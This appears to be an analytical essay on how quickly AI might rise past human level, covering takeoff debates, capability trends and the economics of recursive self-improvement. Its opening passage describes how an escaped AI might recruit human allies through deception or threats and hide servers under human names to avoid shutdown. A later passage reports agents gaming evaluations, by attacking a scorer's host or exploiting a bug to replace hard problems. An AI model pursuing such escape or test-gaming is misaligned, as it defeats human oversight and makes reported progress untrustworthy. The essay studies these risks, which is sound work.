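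Hired people would still work at human speed, but an AI with enough money could hire many at once. Its lack of a body would then matter less, and its leverage would depend on its income and on how well it could supervise people it had never met.

Karnofsky goes further in a post on Cold Takes. He considers AIs that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, and he thinks they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The AIs could provide valuable inventions or ways to make money, and the allies could rent servers and property in their own names. The authorities would then find it hard to recognise the danger, because everything would officially belong to humans. A modest amount of property could house a very large population of AIs, which could go on earning money and recruiting. This is his main answer to people who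 say we could simply switch off the servers.

Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to highly skilled people on another planet who have only the internet, and argues that if we would fear those people, we should also fear the AIs. The comparison makes a convincing case that AIs wouldn't need bodies to be dangerous, but much of the fear comes from the size of the group. He imagines a population that rivals humanity's and shares one goal. A few thousand people, or a few thousand copies of an AI, would be much less frightening.

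People working only through the internet have already earned large sums and found local accomplices. North Korean programmers have taken remote jobs at American companies under false identities, while helpers in the United States received the company laptops and kept them running. Ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, have together collected hundreds of millions of dollars a year from victims they never meet. However, none of these groups has come close to overpowering a state, and relying on accomplices is risky. An accomplice can keep the money, talk to the police or get caught, and American courts have sent some of the North Koreans' helpers to prison.

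Comparing an escaped AI with criminal gangs can overstate or understate what it could do. The gangs' members have bodies, and many of them live in countries that leave them alone. An escaped AI would have neither advantage. But it could copy itself, while a gang can't copy its best member and has to find new recruits when the police catch the old ones.

Lawful organisations can grow large without a shared workplace. The software company GitLab grew to more than a thousand employees and a stock market listing without an office, but it relied on bank accounts, enforceable contracts and a good reputation, all of which would be hard for an escaped AI to get. An AI that stayed with its owner could use the owner's accounts, contracts and reputation. Karnofsky himself expects that people will do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it will be profitable to put them in charge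 of more and more of the economy. An AI that earned its owner money might therefore gain leverage faster than one that escaped, though it would have to keep the owner's trust.

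## Arguments for and against a sudden rise past human level

The slow-human model treats an AGI's ability as fixed. But developers who can build a human-level AI will presumably try to build a better one, and nobody knows how long that would take. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The slow-human model could describe AGI fairly well for much of a takeoff that lasts decades, but it would be out of date almost immediately if takeoff lasts a week.

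### How long a takeoff might last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is roughly 2.8 per cent growth a year, whereas doubling in four years would take about 19 per cent a year. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had, and if it lasted a few years, Bostrom would call it moderate.

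Christiano worked through a simple case in a reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. He assumed that AI can fully replace human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. In the table, human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 3 | 100 | 11 | 111 |
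| 4 | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

World output first doubles within a year between years 5 and 6. Over the previous four years it rose from 101 to 200, and even slight growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so this takeoff just counts as slow. More generally, if AI output multiplies by r each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches

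human output / (r − 2).

If AI output grew fivefold a year, world output would begin its first one-year doubling when AI produced a third as much as people. World output would have risen by only about a third by then, so the takeoff would count as fast.

In the same reply, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Nearly all of the increase, and most of the original 30 per cent, came from cases close to the threshold of that test. He still thought AI and people would need each other's work for a while, which would slow the takeoff.

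Yudkowsky rejects the test. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he expected world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI suddenly killed everyone, because bureaucracy would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy. If he is right, people would see no warning in economic statistics.

### A narrow human range, and the example of the apes

One argument for a sudden rise is that human abilities span only a narrow part of the range of possible intelligence. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, an AI that improved steadily would pass from the bottom of the human range to the top very quickly.

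Grace's chess example counts against this, since machines needed decades to go from amateur to champion. But computers also improved more slowly then than AI does now. Even a narrow range of ability could take years to cross, depending on how much progress that requires and how fast the progress comes. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power (counting better algorithms as extra power) raised an AI's ability by 1.2 standard deviations of the human range. Going from average to one in a million, about 4.75 standard deviations, would take four tenfold increases, or four years at one increase a year. If each increase added three standard deviations instead, it would take about 19 months.

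Barak argues in *The shape of AGI* that ability has grown roughly with the logarithm of computing power, which is a reason to expect a gradual rise past human level. On this view, a model 100 times larger is not 100 times better. GPT-4 took an estimated 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, and he compares the improvement to the difference between a high-school student and a college student, rather than between a chimpanzee and a human. Individual skills sometimes appear abruptly as models grow, but most jobs need many skills, and many abrupt rises average out to a gradual one.

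People who expect a sudden jump most often point to chimpanzees and humans. Little evolution separates the two species, yet humans have built spaceships and chimpanzees have come nowhere near doing so. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a mind's design can open up a huge range of abilities at once.

Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and offspring, and scientific ability came as a side effect. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more evenly. Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one participant adds that the argument works only if the changes were simple. If only complicated changes produce a jump, there is little reason to expect developers to find them.

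The example is less persuasive for language models if Grace is right that human success comes mainly from accumulated culture. Chimpanzees can't pass on what they learn nearly as well as humans can. Language models absorb a large part of human culture in training, long before they can do most of what people do, so they may already have gained much of the benefit that set humans apart.

Bostrom also thought that a new human-level AI might find unused resources, such as internet text it could read at great speed or plenty of cheap hardware it could expand onto. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a commenter asks why its developers would not have used those resources before it reached human level. This objection fits language models well, since developers have already trained them on much of the internet and given them enormous computers. It would not apply to a new method that could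 do far more with the same machines.

### Byrnes's case for a new method

Bostrom summarises the pace of takeoff in an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, the pace of improvement stays the same. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think the effort will rise sharply, usually through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain works in order to make future AI safer, thinks instead that the difficulty will drop.

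In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never become AGI by his demanding standard, which includes founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects the breakthrough to come from a learning algorithm more like the brain's. His main evidence is the brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and he thinks much of the brain is one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units of the cortex. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with that same design, unmodified. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm with these powers exists and that nobody has worked out what it is.

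His estimates are very different from the usual ones:

- Training and running an AGI of this kind at human speed would take something like one graphics card made for gaming.
- Once the method was clearly promising, it would need between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about language models, has millions of person-years of work crossing the same gap.
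- This stage would last two years at most, and a single training run might even cross it within a week. (Thirty person-years is two years' work for a team of 15.)

Byrnes expects so little delay because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models quickly reach a useful level by imitating human writing, but then struggle to get beyond that level. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself, as DeepMind's program AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Getting that far would be most of the work, and a system that could do it would probably keep improving. Byrnes also believes existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such AGIs. If so, the assumption that an AGI is a single mind would fail at almost the same time as the assumption that its ability is fixed.

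An obvious objection is that with so much money at stake, someone would have found such a method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he points to wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as simple ideas that people could have had earlier. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof might turn out to be short. These examples make it plausible that a simple algorithm remains undiscovered, but most of them are little help in predicting how fast it would improve once someone found it.

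Another objection is that developers would already be using speed, copying and larger size before a system reached human level, to make up for its faults. Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff needs some obstacle that allows impressive results but holds the system back from superintelligence for years, and he can't see what it would be. But researchers often discover the hard part of a problem only once they are working on it, so our failure to name such an obstacle for an unknown algorithm is weak evidence that none exists.

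Byrnes's hardware estimate is also open to doubt. Cannell's point about moving data between memory and processor suggests that anything as large as a brain would run poorly on a single graphics card, unless most of the brain's connections turn out to be unnecessary. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "grossly implausible" that one key insight could be enough, given how many-sided human intelligence is and how slowly AI research advanced over 60 years. It adds that no scientific or engineering project gets from clearly below human level to far above it in days. Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses and thinks AGI is probably five to 25 years away. Looking at language models can't rule out his scenario, but the scenario depends on a discovery that no one has made.

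### Many firms and slightly worse versions

The economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden local takeoff in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expects AI to improve as most technology does, through many small innovations spread across many firms that sell to each other, copy each other and hire each other's staff. To leave everyone else behind, one project would have to produce more useful improvements than the rest of the world combined. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* makes a similar point about Bostrom, saying that the effort going into a promising project often increases, but that this does not come close to the project rivalling the whole world in producing what it needs.

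Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that events had contradicted Hanson, who had expected many specialised systems. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players sooner than most people expected, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than its rivals, and GPT-3 could do many tasks nobody had specifically trained it to do. Hanson seems to have underestimated general methods, but he was closer to the truth about copying. In AISI's hacking tests, open models were only months behind closed ones, and several companies now have models of similar strength. However, his argument works best if takeoff is fairly slow to begin with, because a lead of a few months means little if takeoff lasts ten years but could be decisive if it lasts two weeks.

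Christiano's central argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as large an effect. If investors would pay for an AI that could take over the world, others would have paid half as much six months earlier for a weaker one that could transform it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the idea with British economic history, in which even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve.

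There may be exceptions. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, appears to be one, though the records are sparse. The centuries after 1300 come close, but output had fallen before it rose, and an earlier doubling technically disqualifies the case.

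Yudkowsky's best reply to Christiano concerns thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, then

neutrons after n generations = starting number × kⁿ.

Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if k is 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. A small difference in design can therefore separate a useless reactor from a potentially dangerous one. A slightly worse version of an AI might likewise have almost no effect if it fell just short of a threshold.

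Christiano replies that people are already improving AI, and that AI systems add to the rate of improvement as they get better. He expects AI to overtake people when it is about as productive as they are, so progress at that moment would be only somewhat faster than before. He guesses that doubling AI's impact from there would take about a year, not weeks. This is a good argument if AI's contribution grows gradually. It would fail if researchers couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up their work until it was already very capable, and Christiano agrees that a sudden takeoff would then be likely.

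### Why a slow takeoff may still leave little time

Neither side in this debate expects a slow transition. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. As *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains, the early part goes only slightly faster than one would expect, while the last part goes much faster because AI is doing most of the research. A government that waited for the early effects to become obvious would have used up most of the time it had to respond.

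The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. In Davidson's takeoff, a law that took that long would arrive when the systems it described were several generations old. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Smaller shocks would still come first, though, and people would have some chance to learn from them, which they might not in a takeoff lasting days.

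### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR first measured it. Human testers worked on the tasks for up to eight hours each and earned extra for speed or success. METR took an average of the successful testers' times as the length of each task, then gave the same tasks to 12 models released between 2019 and 2025. It fitted a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

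chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours a year later. Over the period covered by the first study, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. More cautious estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months, which is eightfold a year. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach one working week after a year if it doubled every seven months, and nearly two and a half working weeks if it doubled every four.

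The trend is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but systematic errors could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

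The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model could look like a leap on METR's chart if the model's time horizon was rising through this range. The recent acceleration came mostly after the best models had passed 30 minutes, so this effect probably doesn't explain it.

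By May 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did much worse when the work needed judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the tests useful.

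Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this gap between tidy tests and messy work undermines the trend. He compares METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that agents manage far shorter tasks in practice. The length of the tasks that agents completed at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Such data may understate what the models can do, because people don't always give an agent the longest job it could handle. But the data are a better guide than METR's chart to how soon AI can do an ordinary job from start to finish.

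### Epoch's index and signs of a jump

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. The best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose by about nine points a year over the first interval and about 16 over the last. Epoch AI dates the speedup to around April 2024. Progress since then looks fast and fairly steady.

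Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR examined during an 11-week investigation at the company. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October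 2026* (2026).

The evidence from Anthropic fits a lasting acceleration better than a one-off leap at Claude Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this reading because they keep to the faster pace.

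GPT-6 Astra was a clearer surprise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task the model could do without first writing out its reasoning. The result was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and the model did too well on the tasks for a more precise measurement. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade, so Astra was years ahead of their forecast. A particular ability can evidently improve suddenly even when the overall trend is steady.

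These measurements can't settle what happens beyond human level. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so a task that no person could complete has no natural place on its scale. Epoch AI's index depends on tests that people can write and mark, and once models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show how much they have improved. Yudkowsky could accept every point on both charts and still expect a threshold just beyond the last one. Byrnes could too, since he thinks a different kind of AI will make the jump.

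The trends are more informative about the slow-human model, which holds only if progress stalls close to human level. If the horizon doubles every four months, or even every seven, an AGI's ability would stay fixed for less time than many companies take to fill a senior job. Neither chart shows any sign of levelling off, though both track work that a computer can mark much better than work that calls for judgement.

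## AI research carried out by AI systems

Until recently, people did the research behind the rising scores on METR's and Epoch AI's charts mostly without AI help. AI companies now give a growing share of this research to their own models. This recursive self-improvement could accelerate progress even without more researchers or chips. An AGI would then improve partly through its own work.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good but argues that his conclusion may not follow. Even if each machine designed a better successor, improvements could become so much harder to find that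 each one took longer than the last.

With today's models, the loop would work like this:

1. Copies of the current model do research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and producing training data.
2. Some of this work improves AI software. In this debate, software means everything except the hardware, so it includes a model's design, its training method, its data and the programs built around it.
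3. With better software, the same chips can run more copies or train a more capable model.
4. The new copies do more research, or better research.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a feedback loop that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Such a loop would not have to wait for new chip factories, so it could run much faster than one that depended on new hardware.

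Weak versions of the loop already exist. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent based on language models, found improvements that cut the time needed to train such models by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size. Models can also improve their successors by producing training data. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess without any change to its design. It searched for better moves than its first guesses and then trained on what it found. Developers can do something similar with a language model by letting it work on a problem for a long time and training the next model on the best answers.

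### When progress speeds up

Economists describe the loop with an equation for the quality of AI software, A. One way to measure A is by how little computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. If R is the amount of research effort, then

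growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for how researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29 per cent unless research effort rises.

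While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, R depends on how much research the available chips can support, which grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β (r = λ/β > 1). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

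| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 11.2 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| Twenty doublings in total | 67 months | 120 months | 251 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. When r is 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 90 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying before then.

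The table also shows no dramatic change when r passes 1. After ten doublings, the accelerating case is less than twice as fast as the slowing one. For the first few years, the length of the first doubling matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

That first doubling could be short. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all of this research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would become about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.6 and about six times as fast if λ is 0.4. So even a loop that later slowed down could begin with very rapid progress.

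These figures depend on λ staying the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful pieces and put the results back together. Companies have experience of doubling or tripling their research staff in a year, but not of multiplying it by a thousand. The article still concludes that automating research would probably lead to an explosion in technology, though it argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

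### Estimates of r

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio between them. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty. This gives

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort.

Both are continuous rates, so tripling in a year counts as ln 3, or 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. Other estimates of software progress would give very different values of r. If software improved tenfold a year, r would be 2.1. If it improved only 1.5-fold, as one study found for small models, r would be 0.37.

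In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected several published estimates and added his own. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) relied on computer vision, the field that trains AI to interpret images. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for vision and language.

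| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of computing | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

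Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. The estimates also share some evidence. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the same earlier work, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems.

The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also include the computing power used for experiments, and they estimate that the total grows threefold a year. With that figure and Tadepalli's estimate of software progress, r would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. The published estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

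### Whether experiments need more computing power

People who research AI test most of their ideas by training models. If a company suddenly had a million AI systems doing this research, it would have no more chips for experiments than before, and running the systems would use some of those chips. Progress could stall if extra thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments. The optimistic view is that better researchers would design experiments more carefully and avoid useless ones.

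In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' use of computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can largely replace one input with the other, while if it is zero, adding one is useless without adding the other.

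Whitfill and Wu's first model counted all research computing alike and gave an elasticity of 2.58, so plenty of thinking could make up for scarce computing power. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best models, so each experiment needs more computing power as the models grow. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, a million extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computing power. A software explosion would then be possible only if progress could explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

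They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to guess several inputs. For example, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. An error in the ratio does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, especially the second.

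Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper in the past and could continue to. This would help if researchers could keep experiments the same size. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the best models more powerful. If experiments have to grow with those models, the company can't run any more of them than before.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. That would speed up progress but would not by itself keep it accelerating, because the advantage stays the same as the models grow. For that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large models from small ones.

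Some evidence suggests that this will be hard. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which Gundlach and others found that improvements in training methods had raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only when models are large, they will be much less useful to a company that can't increase its training compute. However, researchers may have found this kind of improvement because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for improvements that don't depend on large models.

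Training a new model requires chips and can also take months, and that delay limits how often the loop can repeat. Eth and Davidson think more efficient methods could gradually shorten training runs, though a company might prefer to use the gain to train a better model.

A middle position is that thinking and other inputs each contribute a fixed share. Forethought uses this approach for technology in general and sets the share of thinking at 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70 per cent of spending on research and development. For AI researchers, λ in the equation would then become 0.7 × λ. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress would slow instead of accelerating, because r would drop from 1.2 to 0.84.

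### Letting the hardware grow

Assuming a fixed stock of chips simplifies the mathematics, but AI companies keep buying more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two further effects. Automated research in one field can help another, as when better software helps engineers design chips. Automation also raises economic output, and some of the extra money pays for more research.

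In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years, which in practice means that it accelerates until the model no longer applies. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The six years begin once software research is fully automated, not today.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The software loop has the lowest odds, but it is the most serious challenge to the slow-human model because it could raise an AI's ability within months. The loops that need new chips are slower, since chips take years to design and manufacture, and could transform the world without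 any single year looking explosive.

### DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list seven things that could slow AI progress beyond human level, and what might ease each one. They leave open how large each effect would be.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations, and data that models produce |
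| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient AI |
| Present methods | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | More and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning through interaction, or many AIs working together |
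| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level quickly enough | AI that helps create and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Commercial and military competition |

Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, is a famous example of research getting harder. Keeping it going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people took decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company using AI systems as researchers could start 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips away from other work. This is a good reason to think that harder research alone would not stop progress immediately, but the company could make such an increase only once with the chips it had. Each further increase would require better software or more hardware.

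The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on a huge amount of text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Humanity needed centuries of experiments to develop the theory, so the example doesn't show that an AI working with experimental data would fail. If the barrier is real, it could keep each AI near human level, as the slow-human model assumes, but it would not limit how many AIs could run.

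Evaluation may be the most immediate problem, because a loop that improves AI needs a way to tell which changes help. If the test has a flaw, a system under strong pressure to score well may learn to exploit it, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer. In another study that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

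A research loop with this problem could appear to make rapid progress while making its models worse at tasks outside the test. People could check the results, but the loop would then run only as fast as they could check them.

### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic tries to measure directly how much of its research AI does. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of this work Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether the categories or the scores are reasonable.

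AI can take on a much larger share of the work while the overall pace rises only a little. Anthropic said it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, which is close to that threshold.

Tadepalli's model helps explain why the effect might start small. Suppose AI could do a share a of all research tasks instantly and for free, leaving people to concentrate on the rest. Research output would rise at most by a factor of

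1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61, but he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest gain if σ = 0 | Largest gain if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
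| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

These are upper limits, because they are based on unlimited AI labour and leave out the need for experiments. They are also based on full automation of the tasks AI can do, and Claude's 26 per cent was not fully automated. But they show that automation could have a modest effect for a long time and then a very large one as the last few tasks are automated. Slow progress when a quarter of tasks are automated is therefore weak evidence that progress will still be slow when nine-tenths are.

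OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on. However, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A system that needs this help can still save researchers a lot of time, but it can't run the whole research process by itself.

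Cunningham and colleagues cite further figures from the two companies. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude's choices were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, whereas models released in 2025 had done no better than the researchers. Anthropic's engineers each added roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

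These figures suggest that AI has become much more useful to researchers, but none of them measures discoveries. Engineers can produce eight times as much code without a similar increase in good ideas, and a company may run far more AI just because it has become cheaper or more fashionable.

### An outside test of open-ended research

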